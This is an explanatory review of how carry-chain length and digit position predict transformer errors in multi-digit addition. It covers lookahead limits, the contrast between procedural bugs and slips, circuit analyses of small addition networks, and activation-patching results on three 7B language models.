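# Carry-chain length and digit position as predictors of transformer arithmetic errors

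## Carries, carry chains and the two explanations of failure

Carry-chain length and digit position help predict where transformers, the neural networks behind today's large language models, will make arithmetic errors. When transformers add or multiply long numbers without a calculator, their errors in sums cluster where a carry has to travel through several columns, and their errors in products cluster in the middle digits.

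Researchers study addition partly because it is so well understood. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) point out in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* that nobody knows the correct algorithm for most things a network does, so a proposed account of the network's inner workings may be a plausible-looking artefact. With addition, the right answer is easy to compute and the hard cases are easy to list in advance. Researchers can therefore go beyond measuring how well a model adds and ask whether it fails because its method lacks a part or because it executes a complete method imprecisely.

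### Writing the answer from the left

Addition on paper runs from right to left, so each carry is computed before it is used. To add 358 and 267, we add 8 and 7 to get 15, write the 5 and carry the 1. We then add 5, 6 and the carried 1 to get 12, write the 2 and carry the 1. Finally, we add 3, 2 and the carried 1 to get 6, so the answer is 625. Each column has a raw column sum, which is the total of the operands' own digits (15, 11 and 5 here, from right to left), and an incoming carry from the column on its right (0, 1 and 1).

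A language model normally writes the same answer from the left. It reads and writes text as tokens, which are short chunks such as a word, part of a word, a single digit or, in some models, a group of up to three digits. To produce each new token, the network passes information up a fixed stack of layers, and attention heads in each layer copy information from earlier tokens to the current position. The network then outputs a probability for every possible next token. Under greedy decoding, the software always picks the most probable one, appends it to the text and runs the network again. The network therefore has to produce the 6 of 625 before it has written either of the columns that make it a 6 and not a 5.

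Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) note in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* that in the worst case the first digit of the answer depends on every digit of both operands. On paper, people handle this by starting with the last column and working back one column at a time. That is awkward for a transformer, because its number of layers is fixed while the number of columns varies. In *How do autoregressive transformers solve full addition?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) give an example that ChatGPT 4 was very likely to get wrong when told to answer directly: 633331 + 266667. The answer is 899,998, but the model tended to begin with a 9, as if a carry had reached the leading column, though none does. A digit that is one too large because the model added a carry that wasn't there has a spurious carry, and a digit that is one too small because the model left out a carry has a missed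 carry.

### Three kinds of column

How far to the right one has to look depends only on the raw sums. A column with a raw sum of 8 or less never sends a carry on, because even with an incoming carry it reaches only 9. A column with a raw sum of 10 or more always sends one. A column with a raw sum of exactly 9, called a propagating column, sends a carry on only if it receives one. The sum that ChatGPT 4 got wrong has four propagating columns in a row.

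Quirke and colleagues turn this sorting into an exact method that works from left to right. They label each column 0 for no carry, 1 for a carry, or U for uncertain. To merge two neighbouring labels, they keep the left one unless it is U, in which case they take the right one. In 555 + 448, the raw sums are 9, 9 and 13, so the labels are U, U and 1. These merge to 1, so the answer, 1003, begins with a 1. The units column is never U, because no carry can enter it from the right, so merging as far as that column always resolves the uncertainty.

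The merging rule gives the same result however one groups the labels, so one can merge neighbours in pairs, then merge the pairs, and so on. This settles 64 columns in six rounds instead of 64 steps. Hardware designers have long used the same method. *A logarithmic-depth quantum carry-lookahead adder* describes a classical circuit that assigns a "carry status" to each stretch of binary columns (two 1s in a column generate a carry, a single 1 propagates one) and combines the statuses of adjacent stretches, so it doesn't have to wait for a carry to ripple through.

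This shows that a network of fixed depth can do addition, at least up to some considerable length, so the simplest explanation for the errors, that it cannot, is wrong. Zhou and colleagues support this with a program for ordinary left-to-right addition, written in a restricted language designed to express what transformers compute easily. A fixed number of layers cannot run an arbitrary step-by-step process, but carrying is simple enough to do in parallel. The program is much longer than the one for writing the answer units first. Zhou and colleagues conjecture that short programs are easier for a network to learn. If so, training may well settle on something shorter that works for most sums.

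Carry-chain length, d, is the natural measure of what such a shortcut would miss. It is the number of columns to the right of a digit that one must read before the incoming carry is certain. A chain of length d consists of d−1 propagating columns and one column that determines the carry. In 44 + 28, the tens digit has a chain of length 1, because the units add up to 12 and so produce a carry. In 35556 + 24447, the leading digit has a chain of length 4, with three columns that add up to 9 and one that adds up to 13. Wang and colleagues also use d for chains that could have delivered a carry but don't. They class 35556 + 24442 as length 4, because the last column adds up to 8 but one must still read all four columns to rule out a carry.

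### How rare long chains are

A column can hold 100 different pairs of digits, of which 45 add up to 8 or less, 10 add up to 9 (0 + 9, 1 + 8 and so on) and 45 add up to 10 or more. If every digit is equally likely, 45% of columns stop a carry, 10% propagate it and 45% create one. Ordinary test numbers do not start with zero, so the leading column is slightly different, but about 10% of its pairs still add up to 9.

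From these shares one can work out how often a carry enters a given column. Write q(k) for the chance of a carry into the column k places from the right, with k = 0 for the units. Nothing enters the units column, so q(0) = 0. A column sends out a carry if it creates one or if it propagates one that came in, so

q(k+1) = 0.45 + 0.10 × q(k).

The probability that a carry enters a column with k digits to its right is q(k) = (1 − 10^−k)/2, which gives 0, 0.45, 0.495 and 0.4995 for k = 0 to 3. A carry enters the column exactly when the last k digits of the two operands, read as numbers, add up to at least N = 10^k. Of the N² possible pairs, N(N − 1)/2 do so, which is a share of (1 − 1/N)/2. The probability of an incoming carry is therefore close to one half in every column except the rightmost, and a network that ignored carries would get about half of its digits wrong.

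Long chains are rare. Away from the right-hand end, a chain is longer than m columns when m columns in a row propagate, which has probability 10^−m. About 90% of digits have a chain of length 1, 9% have length 2 and 0.9% have length 3. One digit in 100,000 has a chain of length 6 or more.

Longer sums are more likely to contain a chain because they have more digits. The chance that an n-digit sum contains a chain longer than 1 is about 1 − 0.9^(n−1), or 19% for three digits, 61% for ten and 86% for twenty. Wang and colleagues report about 17%, 56% and 86% for randomly sampled numbers. Their figures make sense only if they include chains that deliver no carry, because a carry passes through a propagating column in only about 9%, 35% and 60% of sums. Most chains are short, and only about 0.6% of ten-digit sums have one of length 4 or more.

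This can make a flawed method hard to detect by testing it on random sums. A method with a lookahead of one column uses one column to the right of the digit it is predicting. If it adds a carry only when that column's raw sum is 10 or more, it answers 555 + 446 with 0901, because it does not account for the carry from the units continuing past the tens. Yet it errs only where a propagating column receives a carry, on about 5% of digits, and it gets about 91% of random three-digit sums and 65% of random ten-digit sums entirely right. Each further column of lookahead cuts the error rate per digit by a factor of ten. With a lookahead of three, one digit in 2,000 is wrong, and a test on a few hundred short random sums could easily miss the flaw.

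The same arithmetic applies to training, where random sums hardly ever include a case that a short lookahead gets wrong. Zhou and colleagues observe that most of the literature uses random operands, and they add a "hard carry" test in which every sum has the longest carry chain its length permits. Their example is 381 + 619 = 1000, with raw digit sums of 9, 9 and 10.

### Measuring the difficulty of a sum

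Chain length is one of several measures in use, and they differ more than one might expect. The crudest is the number of columns that send a carry on. A refinement is the longest run of adjacent columns that do so. Computer engineers define "carry chain" slightly differently. In the common definition, a chain is a sequence of positions that generate and propagate a carry. *Mathematical Modeling of General Inaccurate Adders* (2016) adapts this definition by shifting it one place. Under the common definition, a column whose digits sum to 9 does not count unless a carry enters it.

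In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) call a column a close carry if its total, including the incoming carry, is exactly 9 or 10, so that a change of one could alter whether it carries. To find close-carry errors, they compare a model's answer with the correct one from left to right and stop at the first wrong digit. They record a close-carry error if that digit is one too large and the column to its right totals 9, or if it is one too small and that column totals 10. For 11 + 19 = 30, an answer in the twenties would count. No close-carry error is possible for 199 + 199 = 398, despite the 9 in the answer, because the middle column totals 19.

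The remaining measure is a continuous one. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, define the carry potential of a digit as the raw sums to its right, each divided by the matching power of ten and added up:

Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

where r₁ is the raw sum of the column immediately to the right, r₂ that of the next, and so on. The whole-number part of Φ is the incoming carry. For the leading digit of 123 + 392 + 136, the tens add up to 14 and the units to 11, so Φ = 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51 and the carry is 1. The definition holds for any number of operands, which is a real advantage over the sorting by column type. With three operands the incoming carry can be 0, 1 or 2, and raw sums of 8, 9, 18 and 19 all leave the outgoing carry open.

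Here are four five-digit sums, scored on everything. All have the same raw sum, 5, in the leading column.

| Sum | Answer | Raw sums, left to right | Carries | Longest run of carries | Longest chain (d) | Close carries | Carry potential at the leading digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35556 + 24447 | 60003 | 5, 9, 9, 9, 13 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1.0003 |
| 35556 + 24442 | 59998 | 5, 9, 9, 9, 8 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 0.9998 |
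| 36667 + 26667 | 63334 | 5, 12, 12, 12, 14 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1.3334 |
| 34949 + 24949 | 59898 | 5, 8, 18, 8, 18 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.9898 |

The sums 35556 + 24447 = 60003 and 35556 + 24442 = 59998 differ in only the last input digit, but their answers differ in every digit. A method has to rule out a carry in the second sum as carefully as it has to find one in the first. Chain length, close carries and carry potential reflect this and rate the two sums as similarly difficult, whereas a count of carries makes the second look trivial because it has none.

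Two sums with the same number of carries can also need different amounts of lookahead. Both 35556 + 24447 and 36667 + 26667 have four consecutive carries. In 36667 + 26667, each of those four columns creates its own carry, but in 35556 + 24447 only the units column does, and the other three carry only because they receive one. A method with a lookahead of one column therefore gets 36667 + 26667 = 63334 right but fails on 35556 + 24447 = 60003. Plotting errors against the number of carries mixes sums that need almost no lookahead with sums that need a lot.

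Close carries and carry potential are the same measure at different resolutions. Ten times Φ, rounded down, is the total of the next column, so that column is a close carry exactly when Φ lies between 0.9 and 1.1. Propagating columns, which make up 10% of all columns, are close carries with or without an incoming carry. Columns with a raw sum of 8 and an incoming carry add 4.5%, as do columns with a raw sum of 10 and no incoming carry. The base rate of close carries is therefore 19%, in line with the roughly 20% that Bie and colleagues give.

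A long chain always means a potential very near the threshold, because Φ is within 10^−(d−1) of 1 if the next d−1 columns all propagate. The potential can also be near the threshold when the chain is short. In 34949 + 24949, the leading digit has a potential of 0.9898, but the chain has length 1 because the raw sum in the next column is 8, which is too low to pass on a carry.

### Bugs and slips

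Psychologists faced a similar puzzle about children in the 1970s. Brown and Burton (1978), in *Diagnostic Models for Procedural Bugs in Basic Mathematical Skills*, wanted a system that could explain why a student was making a mistake, not just identify it. They proposed describing the correct procedure formally, making a small change to it, such as deleting a step, and seeing whether the altered procedure reproduced the student's answers. They called such a change a bug, after the programmer's term.

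*Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling* (Brown, Burton and colleagues, 1977), an earlier report on the same work, includes examples from addition. One student answered 328 + 917 with 1345. The student correctly carried 1 from the units to the tens but then added it again in the hundreds, as a child might who counts carries on their fingers and forgets to fold them back. Another student, whose teacher thought for much of a school year that the errors were random, answered 2975 + 1828 with 3191. Whenever a column added up to ten or more, this student wrote down the carry digit and dropped the units digit. From right to left, the column sums 13, 9, 17 and 3 became 1, 9, 1 and 3. The researchers admit that they too had thought the work erratic until they found the rule.

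A bug is a strong hypothesis because it predicts the wrong digits themselves, as well as which problems will produce them. VanLehn's (1983) *Felicity Conditions for Human Skill Acquisition* describes a subtraction bug similar to a missing carry step. A student borrowing across a zero should change the zero to a nine. A student whose procedure lacks that step will answer 305 − 117 with 98 instead of 188, but will correctly answer 315 − 117 with 198 because there is no zero to borrow across.

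Children also make a different kind of error, such as writing 7 − 3 = 5, which VanLehn calls a slip. Experts make slips too. VanLehn reports the common view that slips are errors of performance, part of the "noise" of the human information processor, whereas systematic errors come from mistaken or missing knowledge.

This gives two explanations of transformer errors. An incomplete procedure is a learned method that lacks a step some inputs need, so it fails on a definable class of inputs. For example, the method with a lookahead of one column fails on exactly the sums in which a propagating column receives a carry. In noisy execution, the method would be right on every input if its internal quantities were exact, but their imprecision sometimes changes a digit. Wen and colleagues propose a model of this kind, in which a network estimates the carry potential with some random error and then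 rounds down.

Both explanations predict errors on much the same sums, and both predict digits that are off by one. For the leading digit of 35556 + 24442, a short lookahead ends before the deciding column, and an error of 0.0002 in the carry potential is enough to raise 0.9998 to the threshold of 1. In 36667 + 26667, the deciding column is adjacent, and the potential of 1.3334 would have to fall by more than 0.3334 to cause an error. Accuracy that falls as chains grow longer is therefore consistent with both explanations.

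The two explanations can also be hard to tell apart. For example, a network that adds up only the first two terms of the carry potential gets 0.99 for both 35556 + 24447 and 35556 + 24442, so it misses the carry in the first sum. By the definitions above this procedure is incomplete, because the error is the same every time and comes from a term that the network never includes, but the error in Φ is small enough to look like imprecision. A real network could easily have both a limited lookahead and some imprecision within it.

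The analogy with children is loose in one respect. *Repair Theory* (Brown and VanLehn, 1980) attributes many bugs to students with incomplete procedures who reach an impasse, a point where the next step seems impossible, and improvise a way around it. A transformer has no impasses, because it has to assign probabilities to the next token whether or not it has worked out the carry. The missing step therefore shows up only as some default, perhaps the digit without a carry or whichever digit was more common in training.

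### Competence, performance and what noise can mean

Philosophers and linguists would describe the same contrast in terms of competence and performance, a distinction that goes back to Noam Chomsky's work on language in the 1960s. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, define the two terms without presupposing a human mind. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour matches a standard of success on a task, and competence is the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. On these definitions, a model with an incomplete procedure lacks competence at addition in general, while a model that executes a complete procedure noisily is competent but performs imperfectly.

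Their main complaint is that people who study language models apply the distinction in only one direction. Everyone agrees that good scores do not prove competence, since a giant table of memorised sums would also score well, but bad scores do not prove a lack of competence either. In one of their examples, a small transformer was trained on modular addition, where only the remainder after division by a fixed number matters. It had already formed a circuit that solved the task in general, but answers it had memorised earlier in training kept interfering with its output until further training removed them.

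A sceptic might object to the appeal to "ideal conditions". A nervous student can calm down, but a trained network's imprecision is as permanent as its missing steps, so it is strange to credit the network with a capacity it can never exercise exactly. This seems a fair objection to loose talk of noise. Anyone who claims that a network has a complete procedure should be able to name the quantity that would need to be exact, such as the carry potential, and show that the network computes it from all the columns that matter. Without that evidence, calling the network "competent but noisy" does not explain its errors.

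The word "noise" also needs care because repeating a problem does not separate random errors from systematic ones in a network under greedy decoding. The same input leads to the same internal values and the same digits, so a network that writes 50003 for 35556 + 24447 will write it every time. Choosing tokens at random would make the answers vary, but that randomness enters after the network has computed its probabilities and reveals little about what went wrong before. Repetition is more useful with children, whose slips will probably not recur a week later, but it is still imperfect because VanLehn found that bugs also appear and disappear over short periods, often with no teaching in between.

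Noise here must therefore mean variation across inputs. Two sums can have the same column types in the same places, and so require the same carrying steps, but differ in their digits (a column that sums to 9 can be 4 + 5 or 0 + 9). If the network gets one right and the other wrong, and nothing about the procedure explains which, the errors behave like noise even though each is repeatable. They may also follow a rule that nobody has found yet, as with the student who wrote 3191.

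## Small transformers trained only on addition

A network trained only on addition is small enough for researchers to examine its internal steps, so they can look for a missing carry step directly instead of inferring one from wrong answers. Quirke and Barez (2023) did this with a one-layer network in *Understanding Addition in Transformers*. The layer has three attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which combines what the heads have copied to the current token. Every question adds two five-digit numbers and has a six-digit answer, with a leading zero if necessary, as in 11111 + 22222 = 033333. Each character is one token. Training used fewer than two million of the ten billion possible questions, so the network cannot have relied on memorized answers.

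### Separate work for each digit

The network learns each of the six answer digits as a separate problem. Quirke and Barez tracked its loss on each digit during training. Loss is high when the network gives the correct digit a low probability. The six loss curves fall at different rates, and the curve for the units digit, which never receives a carry, falls fastest.

The network also handles different digits at different steps. Quirke and Barez switched off the calculations at each token position in turn and checked which digits went wrong. Switching off the positions before the equals sign made almost no difference, although the network could have started on the leading columns there. From the equals sign onwards, each position mainly affected the next digit to be written. When they switched off the attention heads just after the equals sign, 97 answers had only the second digit wrong, and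 the next most common error pattern appeared seven times.

Quirke and Barez name some subtasks that any correct method must cover to compute a single digit. Base Add finds the last digit of a column's raw sum. Make Carry 1 records whether the raw sum is 10 or more, and Make Sum 9 records whether it is exactly 9. Two compound subtasks build on these. Use Carry 1 adds a carry that the neighbouring column creates, and Use Sum 9 adds a carry that passes through a neighbouring column whose digits sum to 9.

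For the thousands digit, one head reads the thousands column and supplies Base Add, a value from 0 to 9. A second head reads the hundreds column and distinguishes sums of 10 or more, exactly 9, and less than 9. The third reads the tens column and supplies only whether its sum reaches 10. Together, these outputs have 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 possible combinations, and Quirke and Barez propose that the MLP has memorised the right digit for each. They have no experimental proof of this and note only that the MLP is large enough to hold 60 entries. For the next digit, all three heads shift one column to the right.

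The evidence for the heads is better. Quirke and Barez replaced each head's output with its average over many questions, which removes the head's information but leaves the rest of the network running. On questions without carries, removing the Base Add head raised the loss from 0.05 to 3.7, while removing either of the other two raised it only to 0.08. Over all questions, the Base Add head mattered most, followed by the head on the neighbouring column and then the head on the column beyond it. This order is expected because a digit rarely depends on a carry from two columns away.

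### Where the method stops

The network adds a carry to a column if the next column to the right sums to 10 or more, or if that column sums to 9 and the one after it sums to 10 or more. This two-column lookahead is enough for 45 + 55 = 100, on which the network has low loss, but not for 445 + 555 = 1000, on which its loss is high.

For 77778 + 22222, the raw column sums are 9, 9, 9, 9 and 10, and the rule gives 099000 instead of 100000. The carry from the units reaches the tens and hundreds but not the thousands. The hundreds column sums to 9, so whether it carries into the thousands depends on the tens. The tens column also sums to 9, but the head that reads it detects only whether the sum is 10 or more, so the 9 counts as no carry.

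The network can represent one uncertain column and resolve it using the next, but it can't pass the uncertainty on when the next column is uncertain too. In that case it adds nothing by default, so the rule's only errors are missed carries. It gets 77777 + 22222 = 099999 right because the sum has no carries. ChatGPT 4 tended to begin 633331 + 266667 with a 9 instead of an 8, which adds a carry that isn't there, so a lookahead of two with this default would not explain that error.

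*Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2024), an earlier version of their paper on addition and subtraction, extends this work. A later version includes a one-layer network that reproduces the original result. The network got 12,621 questions wrong per million, or about 1.3%.

The rule predicts nearly the same figure for random sums. A failure requires one column to create a carry and the next two columns to its left to propagate it, which has a probability of 0.45 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.45%. In a five-digit sum, the carry can start in the units, tens or hundreds, so the total probability is 1.35%. If the test questions were ordinary random sums, the missing step accounts for almost all of the network's errors. The small difference might come from the two leading digits, for which the network uses all three heads at the equals sign in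 a way that Quirke and Barez had not worked out.

This agreement is useful because the loss figures in the original paper are less clear than its explanation. The loss curve for Use Sum 9 questions is very noisy, which Quirke and Barez attribute to the long cascades. But in their table of final losses, Use Sum 9 questions have a loss below 0.001, lower than questions with no carries. They consider the table uninformative because the question types differ so much in frequency.

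### Depth and training data

The network failed on long cascades even though Quirke and Barez had already raised their frequency in the training data, so rarity alone does not seem to explain the failure. Quirke and colleagues later report that more cascading examples made training faster but did not lower the final loss. Adding a fourth or fifth head to the single layer did not lower it either, nor did placing extra tokens between the question and the answer to give the network more steps before its first digit. Two layers with two heads each also failed. The smallest change that worked was two layers with three heads each.

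A second layer helps because it can use the first layer's results. One layer can label the columns and the next can merge the labels, whereas a single layer has to do both at once. Kruthoff (2024), in *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, found a similar split in a different type of two-layer network, the encoder-only transformer, which processes the whole input together. The first layer mostly adds the digits in each column. In the second layer, the attention heads determine which positions need a carry and the MLP adds it.

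Even so, these trials do not prove that one layer can't add. In principle, a single head could attend to all the columns to the right, with a weight that falls tenfold per column, and so compute the carry potential in one step. Papailiopoulos maintains a public leaderboard for the smallest transformer that can add two ten-digit numbers, and several hand-coded entries with one layer pass every test, including sums with the longest possible carry chains. One of them, with 33 parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), uses attention to compute a running sum from which it gets the carries, and uses double-precision arithmetic. But entrants can choose the order of the digits, so a perfect score doesn't necessarily mean that the network can work out a leading digit first.

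Researchers have also enriched training data with hard cases in several ways. In *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained a six-layer network with about 10.6 million parameters. Random three-digit sums usually have one or two carries, so they sampled 10,000 examples with roughly 2,500 each for zero, one, two and three carries. They also included more short numbers. Accuracy was consistently higher than with random sampling, but the network never reached 100% when answers were written in the ordinary digit order.

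Balancing sums by their number of carries adds few long carry chains. In a random three-digit sum, the probability that a carry from the units column passes through two columns whose digits each add to 9 is 0.45%. All such sums have three carries, but in most three-carry sums, the digits in every column add to at least 10 without an incoming carry. Raising the share of three-carry sums from about 14% to 25% therefore raises the share of these long chains only to about 0.8%.

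Quirke and colleagues altered their training data to target carry chains because their initial model failed on cascading carries. They changed randomly selected digits in one operand so that those columns summed to 9. In total, they altered 60% of the training questions to include this and other rare cases, some involving subtraction, and left the other 40% random.

Results from a much smaller network suggest that carry-focused training data can help considerably. In *MicroAdder*, Zarechnev and Claude (2026) trained a one-layer network with 57 parameters that got all 10,010 of its ten-digit test sums right, writing the units digit first. (Claude is Anthropic's language model.) For a slightly larger version, only about one training run in ten succeeded when they set the share of carry-focused data at 0.3 and removed that data once accuracy rose. All three runs succeeded when they set the share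 at 0.8 and reduced it on a fixed schedule. Because they changed the share and the schedule together and did only three runs with the new settings, it isn't clear which change improved the success rate.

Depth seems to have limited Quirke and Barez's network more than its training data did, because adding a layer fixed the network and adding hard examples did not. However, the successful deeper networks also had enriched data, so a clean comparison would need two-layer networks trained only on random sums. I would guess that those networks learn long cascades slowly or not at all, since random training data contains hardly any cascades beyond a certain length.

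### The exact method

With a second layer, the networks can use the exact left-to-right method, which labels the columns (TriCase, as Quirke and colleagues call it) and then merges the labels (TriAdd). The carry out of the leftmost column is the first digit of the answer. For each later digit, the network takes the raw sum of that digit's column, adds the merged carry from the column to its right, and writes the last digit of the total.

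The table applies this to 77778 + 22222, next to the rule with a lookahead of two.

| Answer digit | Raw sum | Next two raw sums to the right | Carry with a lookahead of two | Digit written | Carry after full merging | Correct digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hundred thousands | none | 9, 9 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Ten thousands | 9 | 9, 9 | 0 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Thousands | 9 | 9, 9 | 0 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
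| Hundreds | 9 | 9, 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Tens | 9 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Units | 10 | none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two methods agree on the last three digits and differ on the first three, where the carry has to cross at least two propagating columns. Full merging works the same way for longer sums. In 555555555 + 444444448, the units sum to 13 and each of the other eight columns sums to 9, so every uncertain label becomes a carry and the answer is 1000000003.

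The latest version of the work covers 46 networks, of which 16 only add, 7 only subtract and 23 do both. Twenty-nine of the 46 exceed 99.99% accuracy. The two-layer networks that only add fail on at most three questions per million at every length from 5 to 13 digits. The nine-digit network, which has to handle sums like 555555555 + 444444448, fails on none.

Results are less regular for longer sums. The 14-digit network failed on 199 questions per million, while the 15-digit network, which trained for a third longer, failed on only 10. Incomplete training seems to explain the 14-digit network's higher error rate better than a step needed for 14-digit addition but not for 15-digit addition.

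### Evidence from inside the networks

The case that these networks merge labels all the way to the units column depends on what the researchers found inside them, because high accuracy alone would not show it. A ten-digit network that looked ahead six columns would fail on only about two random sums in a million.

The analysis first divides the network into nodes, each consisting of one attention head or one MLP at one token position. In a five-digit, two-layer network, predictions depend on 36 nodes, compared with 21 in the one-layer network. With two layers, some of the computation happens before the equals sign, while the network is still reading the second operand. This makes sense because the first answer digit can depend on every column.

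Switching off a single head at the last digit of the second operand damaged the four leading answer digits but left the tens and units digits intact. This pattern exactly matches the proposed algorithm, in which the head helps to merge the tens and units labels. The hundreds digit and everything to its left require that merged label, whereas the tens digit requires only the carry from the units, and the units digit requires no carry.

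The outputs of several heads also form three clusters, one for each label. Quirke and colleagues arrived at the algorithm after their first two hypotheses failed such tests. A version written in ordinary code made no errors in a million additions.

Later experiments went beyond ablation to activation patching, which copies an internal value from one sum into the network while it works on another. Copying a carry this way changed the answer digit as the algorithm predicts, with matched control copies as a baseline. Quirke and colleagues also varied the carry signal gradually and found that its effect on the digit changed abruptly. When they disabled everything outside the circuit they had mapped in a five-digit network, the network remained accurate.

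The full set of patching tests covers only four networks. For the others, the claim of a shared algorithm depends on automated searches and ablation, which can miss heads that back each other up because removing one changes little. This happened with subtraction, where the first map left out about ten nodes that the network needed. Quirke and colleagues also do not identify a single head that selects the deciding column.

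In the networks for 10 to 13 digits, the internal difference between "carry" and "no carry" shrinks. Quirke and colleagues think this fits a place-value code compressed into a limited range, rather than a change of algorithm. If so, a network could have the complete procedure and still become less precise as sums get longer.

When the five-digit network outputs the hundreds digit, it checks the tens column again and uses the merged label from earlier only when the two disagree. Quirke and colleagues suggest that the network learned the simple check early in training, which was enough for about 90% accuracy, and later added the merged label to handle the remaining cases.

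### A threshold in twenty-digit sums

In *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers*, Jelassi, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained encoder-only networks on sums of up to five digits and tested them on longer ones. They examined the errors of a network that got 57% of 20-digit sums right. Nearly all its failures were on sums with at least three carries, including at least two in a row, and further carries made no difference. Most wrong answers had a few wrong digits, and the errors were concentrated in the two leading positions.

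At face value, a threshold suggests that the network can't handle a certain kind of sum. If the network instead passed carries along one at a time, with a small chance of dropping each one, accuracy should keep falling as the number of carries grows.

Almost every 20-digit sum is above the threshold. About 99.9% of random ones have at least three carries, and about 98.5% have two in a row, so a network that failed for reasons unrelated to carries would produce much the same list of failures. The flat curve above the threshold is more informative, but it doesn't fit a short lookahead well either. With a short lookahead, longer runs of carries should cause more errors because they are more likely to include propagating columns.

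The network also made too many errors for a missing carry step to be a likely explanation. Even with a lookahead of one column, a network would get only about 5% of digits wrong, or at most 10% of sums if the errors were confined to two positions, but this network got 43% of sums wrong. The length of the sums is a more likely cause. Another network got 98.3% of 15-digit sums right but only 18.2% of 20-digit sums, although long chains are only slightly more common in the longer sums. The threshold is therefore weak evidence for a missing carry step.

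Quirke and Barez's network is much stronger evidence. It shows that training can produce an incomplete carry procedure that gets almost 99% of questions right but fails on a class of sums that can be specified in advance. The two-layer networks show that this gap is not inherent in transformers or in writing the answer from the left. However, these are specialised networks of about ten million parameters, and Quirke and colleagues do not claim that large language models add the same way.

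## Carry-chain length in pretrained language models

Large language models learn arithmetic while training to predict general text. Quirke and colleagues could fill their training data with hard carries, but *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) points out that general text never forces a model to learn a systematic way of carrying. Pretrained models might therefore have a gap like that of Quirke and Barez's one-layer network, which could follow a carry through one propagating column but not two.

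### Matched pairs of sums

Wang and colleagues looked for such a gap in Mistral-7B, Llama2-7B and Gemma-7B, three openly available models from 2023 and early 2024 with roughly seven billion parameters. All three split numbers into single-digit tokens.

The test sums come in pairs, such as 13337 + 16663 = 30000 and 13337 + 16662 = 29999. Both sums in a pair have the same run of propagating columns to the right of the leading digit, but the column just to the right of the run creates a carry in only one of them.

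Wang and colleagues gave Mistral-7B 100 sums with the carry and 100 without it for each chain length d from 1 to 15. They put d random digits after each chain, so the numbers had 2d + 1 digits. The numbers therefore get longer as the chains do, and either could cause a fall in accuracy. Comparing sums with and without the carry at the same d avoids this problem because the numbers are equally long.

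At d = 1, Mistral-7B's first-digit probabilities clearly separate sums with a carry from sums without one. From d = 2 onwards they hardly separate the two, and beyond d = 3 they are nearly the same for both.

### Telling the cases apart

Wang and colleagues also give accuracies for all three models at four chain lengths. The last column of the table is the sum of the two accuracies minus 100. This score was calculated for this reference and does not appear in their paper.

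| Model | Chain length (d) | Sums with a carry, % right | Sums without a carry, % right | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 99.2 | 98.3 | 97.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 4 | 30.0 | 80.2 | 10.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 6 | 20.3 | 67.2 | −12.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 10 | 17.9 | 23.3 | −58.8 |
| Llama2-7B | 1 | 91.2 | 98.1 | 89.3 |
| Llama2-7B | 4 | 48.2 | 44.2 | −7.6 |
| Llama2-7B | 6 | 17.3 | 12.4 | −70.3 |
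| Llama2-7B | 10 | 0.7 | 0.2 | −99.1 |
| Gemma-7B | 1 | 99.3 | 99.2 | 98.5 |
| Gemma-7B | 4 | 80.6 | 37.3 | 17.9 |
| Gemma-7B | 6 | 50.0 | 31.6 | −18.4 |
| Gemma-7B | 10 | 25.2 | 26.9 | −47.9 |

Suppose that a model always writes either the digit with a carry or the digit without one. If it ignores the deciding column and adds a carry 30% of the time, it gets 30% of the carry sums and 70% of the others right. The two accuracies add up to 100, so the score is 0. A model that adds carries at any other fixed rate also scores 0, and one that always tells the cases apart scores 100.

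At d = 4, neither Gemma-7B nor Mistral-7B is much better than guessing at whether a sum needs a carry. Gemma-7B adds a carry to 80.6% of the sums that need one, but also to at most 62.7% of those that don't. Mistral-7B usually leaves the carry out, adding it to 30.0% of the sums that need one and at most 19.8% of those that don't. Most of the 50-point difference between the models on sums that need a carry therefore comes from their default answers. ChatGPT 4's spurious carry in 633331 + 266667 is the kind of error Gemma-7B makes.

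Real models also make errors unrelated to carries, and these lower the score. Llama2-7B's score of −99.1 at d = 10 means only that it got almost every sum wrong. If Mistral-7B couldn't distinguish the cases at all at that length, its score of −58.8 would imply that about 59% of its answers contained some other error. The negative scores therefore don't show whether the models still had any information about the carry.

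The scores at d = 4 are more informative, though still rough. Wang and colleagues don't say how many sums each accuracy in the table covers, or whether an answer with only its first digit right counts as correct. If there were 100 sums of each kind, a score of 10 could easily be due to chance.

A score near zero at d = 4 could come from either a short lookahead or noisy execution. The deciding column is four places away, which may be beyond the model's lookahead, and the carry potentials in a pair differ by less than 0.002, so even slight noise could obscure the difference.

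### Attention heads that read the next column

Wang and colleagues used activation patching to find where the models handle carries. One example pair is 44 + 23 = 67 and 44 + 28 = 72, where only the second sum has a carry. They ran a model on both sums, recorded what one attention head could copy from the 8 in the second sum, and inserted it at the 3 in the first. If that head passes on the carry, the model should become more likely to begin its answer to the first sum with a 7. They repeated this for each head and averaged the effect over 100 pairs of sums.

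The most influential head in Mistral-7B raised the probability of the carry digit by about 52 percentage points at d = 1, but the largest effect at d = 2 was about 2 points. In Llama2-7B, the effect fell from about 32 points to 4. Surrounding the sums with digits that did not affect the carry made little difference.

When the model is about to write a digit, the heads that matter at d = 1 attend to the two operand digits one column to the right. For a longer chain, some head would have to attend to the deciding column, several places away. The heads with the largest effect on longer chains don't do this reliably, and their attention is spread unevenly over the digits.

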